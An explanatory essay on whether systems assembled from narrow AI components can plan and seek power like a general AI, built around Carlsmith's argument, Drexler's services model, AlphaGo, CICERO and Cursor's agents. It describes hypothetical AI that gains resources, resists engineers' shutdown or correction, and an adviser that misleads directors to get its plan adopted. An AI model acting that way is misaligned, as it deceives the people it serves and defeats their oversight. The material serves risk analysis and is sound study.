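# Can a collection of narrow AI systems pose the planning and power-seeking risk of one general system?

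## Narrow systems, general systems and the worry about power-seeking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system does one kind, or a few closely related kinds, such as playing Go, translating text or finding tumours on a scan. A general system does many unrelated kinds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for a single system that could do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns systems at or near AGI. In the usual scenario, one very capable system pursues an aim its designers did not intend, works out through planning that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help, and tries to get them.

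People can also build AI in pieces. A *component* is a single AI system, or a single model in a fixed role, that does part of a larger task. An *assembled system* is several components connected so that one uses the output of another. For example, one component might propose plans, another score them, another report results and another act. Dividing the work this way might keep the usefulness of a general system without the danger, since no component resembles the single scheming AI that people usually imagine. Whether it does depends on what "narrow" means and on which properties make a general system dangerous.

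### Two ways to be narrow

"General" can describe what a system is able to learn or what it can already do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objects that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI conflates the two. MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, shows the difference. The same training method can learn chess, Go, shogi or Atari video games, so MuZero is fairly general as a learner, but a program trained on chess can only play chess. A large language model learns to continue text by training on vast quantities of it, and can then translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about law. Official descriptions tend to go by what a system can already do. For example, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025),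 describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating and generating images.

Both readings matter for risk, because a component's current abilities affect the harm it could do today, and its ability to learn affects how long it will stay narrow.

Components can also be narrow for different reasons. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is *narrow by ability* because it models only the Go board and could not write a letter under any instructions. A general language model that a bank uses only to check whether draft letters contain a customer's account number is *narrow by assignment*. It could also write the letters, or write a program to send them, but nobody has asked it to or connected it to the systems it would need. The bank could change both the instructions and the connections in an afternoon. Some cases fall in between. GPT-3, an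 early large language model from OpenAI, acquired a fairly general ability by predicting text, and its developers then trained it further on particular tasks such as coding.

### The properties that make a planner dangerous

Carlsmith's report gives a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In April 2021 he put the probability that all six steps are true at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. The first step concerns systems with three properties, none of which is generality.

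One is *advanced capability*, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith deliberately chose this standard over AGI. A system that excelled at hacking and could do little else might meet it.

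The next is *agentic planning*, which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. "Agent" has no settled definition. Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, takes agency broadly, as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Carlsmith has a more specific idea in mind, a planner that uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. His central case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and the system need not contain an explicit formula for them. It only has to fit this pattern closely enough for us to predict its behaviour from the pattern. By that standard AlphaGo counts as a planner, unlike a thermostat. A language model that writes an excellent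 business plan on request also doesn't qualify, unless it writes the plan to bring about an objective of its own.

The last property is *strategic awareness*. The model that the system plans with must cover the wider world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the model could answer certain questions about as well as a person could, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use the answers when it plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thought the self-driving cars of 2021 lacked it too, although he counted at least some of them as planners. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so some systems will be hard to classify.

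A planner with this awareness might want power because power is useful for many different goals. This follows almost from Carlsmith's definition of power, which is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Money, for example, is as useful to a laboratory that wants to cure a disease as to a firm that wants to sell perfume. Similarly, the more options a planner has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome it ranks highly, whatever its ranking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, listed several intermediate goals of this kind, including staying in existence, protecting one's objectives from change, and acquiring resources and better technology. Carlsmith also cites a small example from OpenAI's research, in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. OpenAI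 rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the players learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, because doing so could decide the game. It is unclear how much planning this involved, and nobody had tried to discourage it. There are also formal results on power-seeking, but how widely they apply is disputed, for example in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

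*Power-seeking* is gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with many objectives. The worry is about power-seeking that the designers did not intend. Carlsmith separates it from ordinary malfunction with the example of a controller for an electrical grid. The designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the controller does nothing to stop engineers from finding and correcting the fault, and the harm it can do is limited by the power it already holds. If the controller instead broke into outside computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers' efforts to take it off the grid, that limit would no longer hold. The engineers would also face a system that works against them, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up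 but does not resist the effort.

This is why the properties matter in combination. Advanced capability gives an attempt at power some chance of success. Strategic awareness lets the system model how power would help it meet its objectives, and agentic planning lets it act on that model. The objectives must also be flawed, since good ones can rule out illegitimate means. Even then, Carlsmith presents the link to power-seeking as an empirical hypothesis about what to expect by default. A system could have all three properties and flawed objectives and still never consider a plan that involves seizing power. He names the step from these conditions to power-seeking as one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

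### Planners with many parts

None of these definitions requires a single model. Carlsmith writes that a system with advanced capabilities can consist of many smaller systems interacting. He does not assume that the parts of an agentic planner must be agentic planners themselves, and he sketches a company whose strategy comes from parts that are not. He was replying in part to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued in 2019 that very capable AI might take the form of many task-specific services rather than one general agent. Carlsmith keeps this view in a later essay, where he says that if people build an agent out of more modular parts, his discussion applies to the agent as a whole. These definitions allow for a planner assembled from parts, but they do not show that anyone can build a good one or that one might come about by accident.

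Many of today's assembled systems use language models. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. To make a *language-model agent*, a programmer writes a surrounding program called the *scaffolding*. The scaffolding gives the model a written goal and a description of the situation, reads the reply, and carries out any action the reply specifies, such as running code, searching the web or sending an email. It then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the reply marks the task as complete or the program reaches a limit. The 2024 essay *Decomposing Agency* uses "scaffolding" more broadly, for whatever connects the pieces of a divided agent, meaning both the form in which information passes between them and which piece connects to which.

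Connecting several agents takes more scaffolding of the same kind. In a common arrangement, one component, the *orchestrator*, receives the overall goal, divides it, and writes instructions for the others. Each of them works from its own text with its own tools and sends back a result. The orchestrator then combines that result with the rest or returns it for another attempt. A builder can also fix the sequence in advance, so that a draft always goes to a checker and then to publication, or let the components post messages that all of them can read.

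The same model can fill all of these positions. A system advertised as a team of ten specialists may be one general model given ten different sets of instructions. Each component is then assigned a narrow task but is able to do others, so the system lacks whatever safety comes from components being unable to do anything else.

Four roles cover most of the relevant cases, and the electrical grid can again serve as the example. The *planner* proposes plans, such as schedules for how much current each line should carry. The *evaluator* scores them, perhaps by the number of households each would keep supplied. The *measurer* reports what happens, such as demand, faults and outages. The *executor* carries out the chosen plan by opening and closing switches. This kind of planner need not be an agentic planner, since it may only generate proposals without being motivated to see any of them carried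 out.

*Decomposing Agency* divides agency slightly differently, into goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity. The last three match the executor, the measurer and the planner fairly well, but goals don't clearly correspond to any one component. They may be in the evaluator's scoring rule, in a sentence of instructions that the scaffolding passes to the planner, or partly in each. An engineer who inspected only the planner could therefore learn nothing about what the grid system as a whole was working towards.

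### Three questions in one

The question of whether a collection of narrow systems can pose the same risk as a general one has three parts. Can the collection match a general system's capability, meaning that it can do as wide a range of tasks equally well? Can it plan, so that its actions as a whole follow from a model of the world and a set of objectives? Would it seek power in ways its designers did not intend?

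A collection of narrow systems may cover a wide range of tasks without planning. Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses among the tasks that do not seem to require agentic planning. A firm could connect a hundred such services and do an enormous amount of work without anything in the arrangement choosing actions to achieve a later result. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats the agency of language-model agents as independent of measures of intelligence, and proposes measuring it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal.

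A system that can plan will not necessarily seek power. AlphaGo plans well but has no model of anything it could seize. Even a planning system with strategic awareness might not seek power, and Carlsmith, who concedes that his earlier work left this part too vague, tries to specify in a later essay what else is needed. The system's behaviour in the case at hand must actually come from planning, which the ability to plan does not guarantee. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead for it to win power and use it. It must also judge its best plan for seizing power to be better than its best plan that avoids doing so, after counting the chance of failure and any aversion to the means. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* draws a related distinction, taken from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, between the claim that power would be useful for most goals and the claim that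 very intelligent agents will in fact pursue it.

Even if a collection of narrow systems falls well short of general ability, it could still plan and seek power, because advanced capability requires only the ability to do some set of tasks that confer power.

Capability, planning and power-seeking therefore require different evidence. If five models together repair more software faults than one model does, that is evidence about capability. To show planning, an experimenter would change what the measurer reports or the rule the evaluator scores by, and check whether the system's choices change in the right way. There can be evidence of one kind of failure without evidence of another. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the objectives people write for them, but no public example, at that date, of misaligned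 power-seeking. A test for power-seeking has to give the system a chance to take resources or access that its designers did not mean it to take, and then establish whether it took them because they would help it achieve its objective.

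## How components that do not plan can make a system that plans

Carlsmith's definitions allow a system to plan even if none of its parts do. In his example, a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term strategic planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the predictor will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into sub-tasks for further systems. None of these systems needs to have the goal of raising earnings by means the judges would accept, but together they plan for it. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with suggesting this sort of example in discussion.

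### The argument behind the example

The argument starts from Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, which depends on how a system behaves, whatever its internal layout. A collection of narrow systems might fail stricter tests for being one agent.

The next premise is that planning divides into three smaller jobs: proposing actions, predicting and rating their outcomes, and choosing an action, taking it and observing the result.

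It must also be possible for a system to do one of these jobs without doing the rest. This premise is empirical and the most open to doubt. A program can predict earnings without having any objective about them. But Carlsmith notes that a very sophisticated predictor might do better if it planned its own work, for example by deciding what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Such a component would be a planner, although it would plan its forecasting and not the company's future. He is cautious about this argument because people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a machine needs for a task. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the language models that could do it planned at all.

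The last premise is that someone can connect the components so that the ratings determine which proposal the system carries out and the results correct later ratings. The whole system then does everything in the definition, although no single component does.

Carlsmith claims that the automated company can plan and also has strategic awareness. For that, the earnings predictor must model the effects of gaining and losing influence, such as what would happen if the company bought its main supplier or won over a regulator. The predictor does only one job, but it needs broad knowledge of the world to do that job well.

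### Once round the loop

Carlsmith's plan generator is the planner in the four-role scheme, and his two predictors are evaluators. The system that splits up the plan and the systems that receive the sub-tasks are all part of the executor. His sketch has no measurer, but a company would need one to find out whether a plan was working.

The planner receives a description of the company's situation and proposes candidate plans. Each evaluator uses the same description to score every plan. The scaffolding applies a selection rule to the scores and passes one plan to the executor, which turns it into orders, contracts and payments that change the company's situation. The measurer then produces a report from sales records and bank statements. The evaluators use the report to correct their predictions, and the planner uses it to base its next proposals on the new situation.

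The system chooses the plan p with the highest predicted earnings, S(p), among those whose predicted probability of approval by the judges, A(p), is at least the minimum acceptable level, t.

Suppose a chain of shops uses this rule with a threshold of 0.5, and the planner proposes three plans.

| Plan | Predicted earnings ($ million) | Predicted approval | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close two warehouses | 4 | 0.9 | Yes |
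| Hide a product defect | 7 | 0.3 | No |
| Open shops abroad | 6 | 0.8 | Yes |

Hiding the defect has the highest predicted earnings but fails the approval test, so the system opens shops abroad. A year later, the measurer reports that the new shops earned 3, not the predicted 6. If the evaluator replaces its prediction with the reported figure, the foreign shops now score 3 and closing the warehouses still scores 4, so the system switches to closing the warehouses. No component had to understand the company's strategy for the system to change course. The measurer reported the earnings, the evaluator corrected its prediction, and the scaffolding applied the same rule again.

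How quickly the system changes course depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each report. If the evaluator moves its prediction only halfway towards the reported figure, the prediction for the foreign shops falls from 6 to 4.5. That is still above 4, so the shops stay open. A second report of 3 would lower the prediction to 3.75, and the system would then switch.

### Where the objective is

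Now suppose that, before opening any shops, the company changes only the evaluator, replacing the earnings predictor with one that predicts cuts in carbon emissions. The new evaluator scores closing the warehouses at 5, hiding the defect at 0 and opening shops abroad at −2, and the system closes the warehouses straight away. The planner has proposed the same plans and the executor can still carry out any of them, but the system now works towards cutting emissions instead of raising earnings. Keeping the earnings predictor and lowering the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would be a smaller change with a worse effect, because the system would then hide the defect.

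The system's objective depends on its other components as well as the evaluator. If the scaffolding chose the plan with the lowest score instead of the highest, the same components would pursue the smallest earnings that the judges would allow. The measurer also affects the objective, because the evaluator learns from its reports. Suppose the measurer counts sales instead of earnings, and reports 9 for foreign shops that earned 3. The evaluator then raises its prediction to 9, and the system keeps the shops. After enough such rounds, the "earnings predictor" predicts sales. The planner has some influence too, because the system cannot choose a plan that the planner never proposes.

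The objective therefore depends on how the parts connect: which plans the system considers, which number it uses to choose between them, and which reports it uses to correct that number.

### Taking away one link

Without a planner, the evaluators can only rate a fixed list of options that somebody has written. The system may still choose well from the list, but it can't find a plan that nobody thought of.

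Without an evaluator, the executor has to carry out whatever the planner proposes. The results might still look intelligent, because a language model that has learned from many good business plans will often write sensible ones. But the system would only be generating plans, not doing agentic planning, because none of its choices would depend on what a plan was likely to bring about. If opening shops abroad suddenly became certain to lose money, the system would have no way to take that into account when choosing a plan.

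A system without a measurer still plans, because it picks actions by their predicted outcomes. But it cannot learn that a prediction was wrong, so the company would keep running foreign shops that earn 3 when closing the warehouses would earn 4.

Removing the executor leaves an adviser that shows a ranking to the company's directors, who can act on it or ignore it. Carlsmith allows that even a system that only answers questions can be an agentic planner. An answer can be an action if the system selects it for its effects.

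Whether an adviser does this can depend on how it scores advice. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes scoring advice by what would happen if the client took it from scoring it by what happens as a result of giving it, which includes the chance that the client takes it. Suppose that opening shops abroad is worth 6 if the directors agree and nothing if they refuse. An honest description persuades them half the time, and a misleading one nine times in ten. An adviser that scores advice by the results of giving it values the honest description at 3 and the misleading one at 5.4, so it misleads the directors to get them to carry out its plan. An adviser that assumes the directors will take its advice values both descriptions at 6, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Drexler recommends building the second kind of adviser.

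### Three planners that people have built

AlphaGo is a planner of this kind, although it plans only in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a version in which a *policy network* takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned by predicting human players' moves in 30 million positions, and its predictions were correct 57 percent of the time. A *value network* takes in a position and estimates who will win. Neither network looks ahead through possible continuations.

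A search program provides the lookahead by simulating many lines of play. At each step, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. The first is the average result of earlier lines through that move. The second is a bonus that is larger if the policy network gave the move a high probability and shrinks each time the search tries it. At the end of a line, the search averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and uses that average to update every move in the line. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move the search has visited most often. The policy network is therefore the planner, while the value network and the quick playouts are evaluators. The search compares the options and models the position each move would lead to.

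*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) points out that each of these parts can also choose moves alone or in other combinations, so researchers can check what each adds. Silver and his colleagues trained the policy network further through games against earlier versions of itself, then let it play without any search. It won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. A component that doesn't look ahead can therefore beat a program that does, so good performance alone is poor evidence of planning. The complete AlphaGo was much stronger. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, then beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none.

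It is hard to judge a system by its parts, because a component that performs better alone can make the whole system perform worse. AlphaGo's further-trained policy network beat the original network in more than 80 percent of their games, but AlphaGo played better with the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the further training concentrates on the single best move. When the proposed moves are all similar, the evaluator has little to choose from.

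Meta's CICERO combines components with different skills to play the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning module that predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses CICERO's moves in response. The module gives a separate dialogue model an *intent*, which is a set of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to, and the dialogue model turns this into a message. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken CICERO's position. CICERO recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, so the other players' replies can change the plan.

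The dialogue model was a fairly small language model that had learned to imitate messages from human games. The planning module supplied the intents, so the dialogue model did not have to learn much about which moves were legal or wise. In a test of what this connection added, expert players rated messages from 126 game situations. The share of messages that fitted CICERO's plan was 76 percent when the dialogue model received neither the intent nor the state of the board, 83 percent with the board alone, and 93 percent with both. CICERO then played 40 online games against 82 people who had not been told that one opponent was a machine, and its average score was more than double theirs.

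One of the filters worked much like the scoring of persuasion in Drexler's contrast. It predicted how the other players would act after each possible message, and rejected messages that lowered the expected value of CICERO's intended moves. The developers added it to stop CICERO from revealing its plans to an enemy. Although the dialogue model had only learned to imitate, the assembled system chose messages partly for their effect on the people who read them. However, Bakhtin and colleagues note that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

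A more recent system can take a much wider range of actions. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, ran hundreds of language-model agents on a single software project. The agents began with equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. They held tasks too long, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Changing the file's rules helped, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe edits.

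Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each took one task and finished it without coordinating with other workers or considering the wider project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. When Cursor gave this system the goal of building a web browser from scratch, the agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In another trial, they spent more than three weeks converting part of Cursor's own software from one programming framework to another. The result passed early automated checks but needed careful human review. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement to a software team.

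The match with the four roles is loose. The judge does not compare rival plans, so much of the evaluation must happen inside the planners. The planners are also general language models working as agents, and any of them may be able to plan by itself. Cursor's project is therefore weak evidence that components that do not plan can form a system that does. It is better evidence that a goal can persist when the components working on it are replaced, since the project continued even though each cycle began with fresh agents. All of this is the company's own account, and the comparison between designs was informal. Lin also reports that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the choice of models or the program around them, so much of what steered the system was ordinary text.

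### Planning by design and by accident

People designed all of these systems to pursue a goal. Carlsmith says the same of his automated company, whose planning is not "emergent" in the sense of accidental or unanticipated. The division-of-labour argument therefore shows at most that engineers who want a planner can build one from parts.

Carlsmith mentions that modular systems might interact in complex ways and produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, but he gives no detailed example. Suppose a retailer uses one model to draft promotional emails and another to forecast sales. An employee tired of comparing drafts writes a short program that sends whichever draft has the highest forecast. Months later, a colleague connects the sales records to the forecaster to keep it accurate. The retailer now has a planner, an evaluator, an executor and a measurer in a closed loop, though nobody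 set out to build one. If the program had no forecaster and only repeated whichever email had sold most in the past, it would be learning by trial and error without predicting anything, so it would not meet Carlsmith's definition.

This planner would be very limited because it can only send emails. Carlsmith gives accidental planning less weight than the usefulness of planning. He expects people to build planners mainly because many of the tasks they want done call for planning, and he would be substantially comforted if that turned out to be false.

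### One general system described by its parts?

A critic might reply that the automated company is one general strategist whose abilities Carlsmith has merely labeled as separate systems. If so, we would learn nothing new about narrow AI from the example.

Drexler's report describes a system for engineering design in which one part discusses with people what they want, another turns their wishes into technical specifications, and the core repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs. He argues that this system is no more complex than a single general agent with the same engineering skills, because the agent would have to do the same jobs internally: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." A critic could use the same comparison to argue that a system that does all the jobs of a general agent is a general agent whose parts are visible.

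Drexler's conclusion is more reassuring. He points out that no component in his design system has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world, and thinks using such components minimises or avoids the classic risks of AI agents. This is fair as a claim about the components, but it doesn't settle what the whole system will do. No component of the shop chain had the task of finding the most profitable plan that the judges would accept, yet the system found it. The kind of goal Drexler has in mind is a better reason for confidence, because a design task uses limited means for ends that are limited in space, time and value. This reason depends on what the system scores, so it would apply equally to a single agent with the same limited task.

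The argument can accept the critic's point about planning, since it concludes that the whole system is a planner. The remaining question is whether the divisions between components are real. One test is whether a component could do its neighbours' jobs. AlphaGo's components mostly could not. The value network outputs a single number and needs something else to supply positions for it to compare. CICERO's dialogue model could write to an ally but depended on the planning module for most of its strategy. The boundaries in Cursor's system are much weaker. The company tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between pieces of work, then removed it because the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Cursor's components are narrow because of the jobs they are assigned, so the description "one general system in several roles" fits them fairly well.

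The objection is therefore strongest against Cursor's agents, the system with the widest reach. They worked on large, open-ended projects, but general models filled every role. AlphaGo and CICERO show that components narrow by ability can make a planner, but both planned inside a board game. None of the three systems combines components that are narrow by ability with a model of the world broad enough for strategic awareness.

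The automated company would need such a model in its earnings predictor. Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep to one bounded task, such as translation, so the predictor might do a narrow task using a broad model. If "narrow" means that every component models only a small part of the world, the system would still plan, by the same argument, but its strategic awareness would have to come from somewhere else. Separate predictors for markets, courts and suppliers might together model enough of the world, but another component would have to work out how a change in one area affects the others, and it would need a fairly broad model of its own.

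## When a collection counts as one agent

The chain of shops counted as a planner because its behaviour fitted Carlsmith's definition, even though none of its components planned. Other definitions of an agent are stricter or use different criteria, so they might give another answer. Three kinds of test are worth comparing: whether an objective predicts what the collection does, whether the collection would act differently if its actions had different effects, and whether it has beliefs and goals as a group.

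Four collections make useful test cases: a firm that sets prices to make a profit, a market in which many merchants trade grain, a router, and the four-role loop that ran the chain of shops. A *router* is a program that reads each query and passes it to one of several language models, for example coding questions to one and legal questions to another.

### Predicting behaviour from an objective

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting some systems by taking the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that a system has certain beliefs and goals and working out what it would then do. List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that Dennett counts a system as an agent whenever this method predicts its behaviour well and often. The method doesn't help with a volcano, which we understand better through physical laws.

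Carlsmith's standard also depends on prediction, but the behaviour has to fit the pattern of planning. A thermostat therefore fails, even though we would predict its behaviour correctly by saying it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. He still counts a system as a planner if it turns out to consist of simple if-then rules, since all complex thinking consists of simple steps.

The firm passes both versions. Economists routinely predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximise profit, and List suggests that a firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. The four-role loop also passes. Someone who knew only that the chain of shops wanted the highest earnings its judges would accept could have predicted that it would open shops abroad and change its plans when those shops did poorly.

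The router probably doesn't count as one agent. A list of its rules predicts its behaviour at least as well as assuming that it wants each query to reach the best model, and the list also predicts when it will send a query to the wrong place. The market is harder to classify. If we assume that each merchant wants a profit, we can predict that merchants will send grain north when a harvest fails there, and that they will send it elsewhere if the hungry people have no money. Assuming that the market wants to feed people predicts only the first case.

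Attributing goals to something may help us predict its behaviour without describing anything real about it. List therefore treats successful prediction of this kind as good evidence of agency, but not as what makes something an agent. He argues that firms and states really are agents because social science cannot explain their behaviour without attributing goals to them, and we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories cannot do without, as we do with gravity. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because calling them one explains nothing. Cooperation isn't enough either, so List regards workers who strike together as separate agents rather than one.

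We can also interpret a system as an agent when it has no effect on the world. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agents as machines whose internal states we can consistently interpret as solving a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation. Even if a machine has no outputs, we can interpret its internal states as influencing the world. Its "actions" exist only in that interpretation, so it could not harm anyone. A test of agency for judging risk should therefore include the actual effects of a system's actions.

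### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose such a test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block water as well as a valve does, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

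Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

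and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should start going left.

The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps from repeated trials. If the experimenter moved the cheese only once, after the mouse had learned its usual location, the mouse would still go right, but that would not be evidence that it isn't an agent. By changing one part of the situation at a time, an experimenter can work out which events are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. This can show that there are several agents where an observer had assumed one.

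The chain of shops passed this kind of test when it changed course after the foreign shops did worse than expected. Without a component to measure results, it would have failed, although Carlsmith would still count it as a planner. We can correct a person's forecast by telling them it is wrong. An engineer could correct the evaluator's forecast by hand, but it is unclear whether that would inform the system or replace part of it.

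A router with fixed rules is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it would keep sending coding questions to the coding model even if an update ruined that model. They say the same of a thermostat that doesn't adapt when its heater starts to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that an AI system has learned by trial and error usually doesn't meet the definition once training has ended, though the training process does. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

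The router and the engineers who retrain it on customers' ratings would therefore pass together. If a program retrained the router every night, the two could pass with no people involved, although Carlsmith would not count them as a planner unless they made predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* would give a different answer, because its definition considers only the machine as it stands, regardless of how it was made.

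The grain market adapts constantly, but whether it passes the test depends on which outcome the adaptation serves. Suppose that grain sent north begins to spoil before anyone can eat it, while the government there still pays for every sack on arrival. The merchants know about the spoilage and keep sending grain, so they were never adapting to relieve hunger. If the government stops paying, they stop sending, each for his own profit. By this test, the market is many agents rather than one. Similarly, a network of AI services that trade with each other might jointly have general capability, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis supposes, without being one agent.

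Agency in this sense can come in degrees. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton's definition with three conditions: a system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first, in a basic form. A self-driving car models how steering and braking change its position, while a human can also imagine what would have happened had they acted differently. Miehling and colleagues rank a language model below the car, arguing that it has only correlations between prompts and responses. However, they argue that a collection can have more agency than its components, because each component gets what it lacks by interacting with the world and the other components. Agency here means freedom in choosing the means to a given goal, so a system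 can have a great deal of it without ever choosing a goal of its own.

### Groups with views of their own

List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. The firm meets these conditions through its accounts and forecasts, its targets, and its employees. The loop also seems to qualify, since the evaluators' predictions and the measurer's reports represent how things are, the selection rule picks out what the system works towards, and the executor acts. The router represents what kind of query it has received, but nothing in it clearly represents a desired outcome. In the market, prices carry a lot of information about supply and demand, but the merchants have no common goal.

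A group that meets these conditions also needs views consistent enough to act on, and voting does not always produce them. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open shops abroad if and only if doing so would be both profitable and legal.

| | Profitable? | Legal? | Open the shops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
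| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List describes the same pattern in a court of three judges, and credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with seeing that it can arise in any group that forms collective judgments. Pettit called it the *discursive dilemma*.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem if the new rule must work for every consistent combination of members' judgments, give each member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that question. List and Pettit proved that no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments on connected questions like these.

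The company has to give something up. The directors can vote on the premises and accept what follows, but then the shops open even though two of the three directors oppose it. They can vote only on the conclusion and keep the shops closed, but then the company has no agreed reason for keeping them closed. Or they can let one director decide everything. If they vote on the premises, the company's view on opening the shops no longer depends only on the directors' views on that question.

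List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude that none of its members holds. If opening the shops also required that customers abroad want the products, and each director doubted a different one of the three requirements, each requirement would pass by two votes to one. The company would then open the shops even though all three directors thought it should not.

The same could happen to an assembled system in which three language models replace the directors and a short script counts their votes on each requirement and applies the rule. The system would open shops that every model would have advised against if asked directly. An engineer who asked each model about the final decision would predict the wrong result, because the decision depends on how the script combines their votes.

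List describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. But he notes that people make up a group, so its attitudes depend directly on theirs, whereas people usually only design an AI system and switch it on. An assembled system resembles a group in this respect, because its components make it up.

Not everyone accepts that the group in these examples is an agent. Members can vote strategically. If the company votes on the premises, Director B can get the outcome he wants by also voting "no" on profitability, which defeats that premise two to one. Someone who treated the board as a single agent would conclude that it had become more pessimistic about profits, when only B's tactics had changed. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups exist at all, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael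 Tomasello's evolutionary work on how individuals align their intentions.

### Committees whose members can veto

A common way to model an agent is with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Various theorems seem to show that a system without a utility function must waste resources or let others exploit it. If this were right, any collection that avoided these mistakes would in effect be one agent with one objective.

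Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that a committee can escape this conclusion. Suppose two people share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both agree. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can lead them in a circle of trades that costs them money at each step, because one of them would veto a step that made him worse off. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of outcomes, provided the preferences contain no such circles.

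He had financial markets in mind. Traders only accept trades that don't leave them worse off, so a market as a whole is hard to exploit. But which trades go through depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently, and no single utility function over what an outsider can see describes them.

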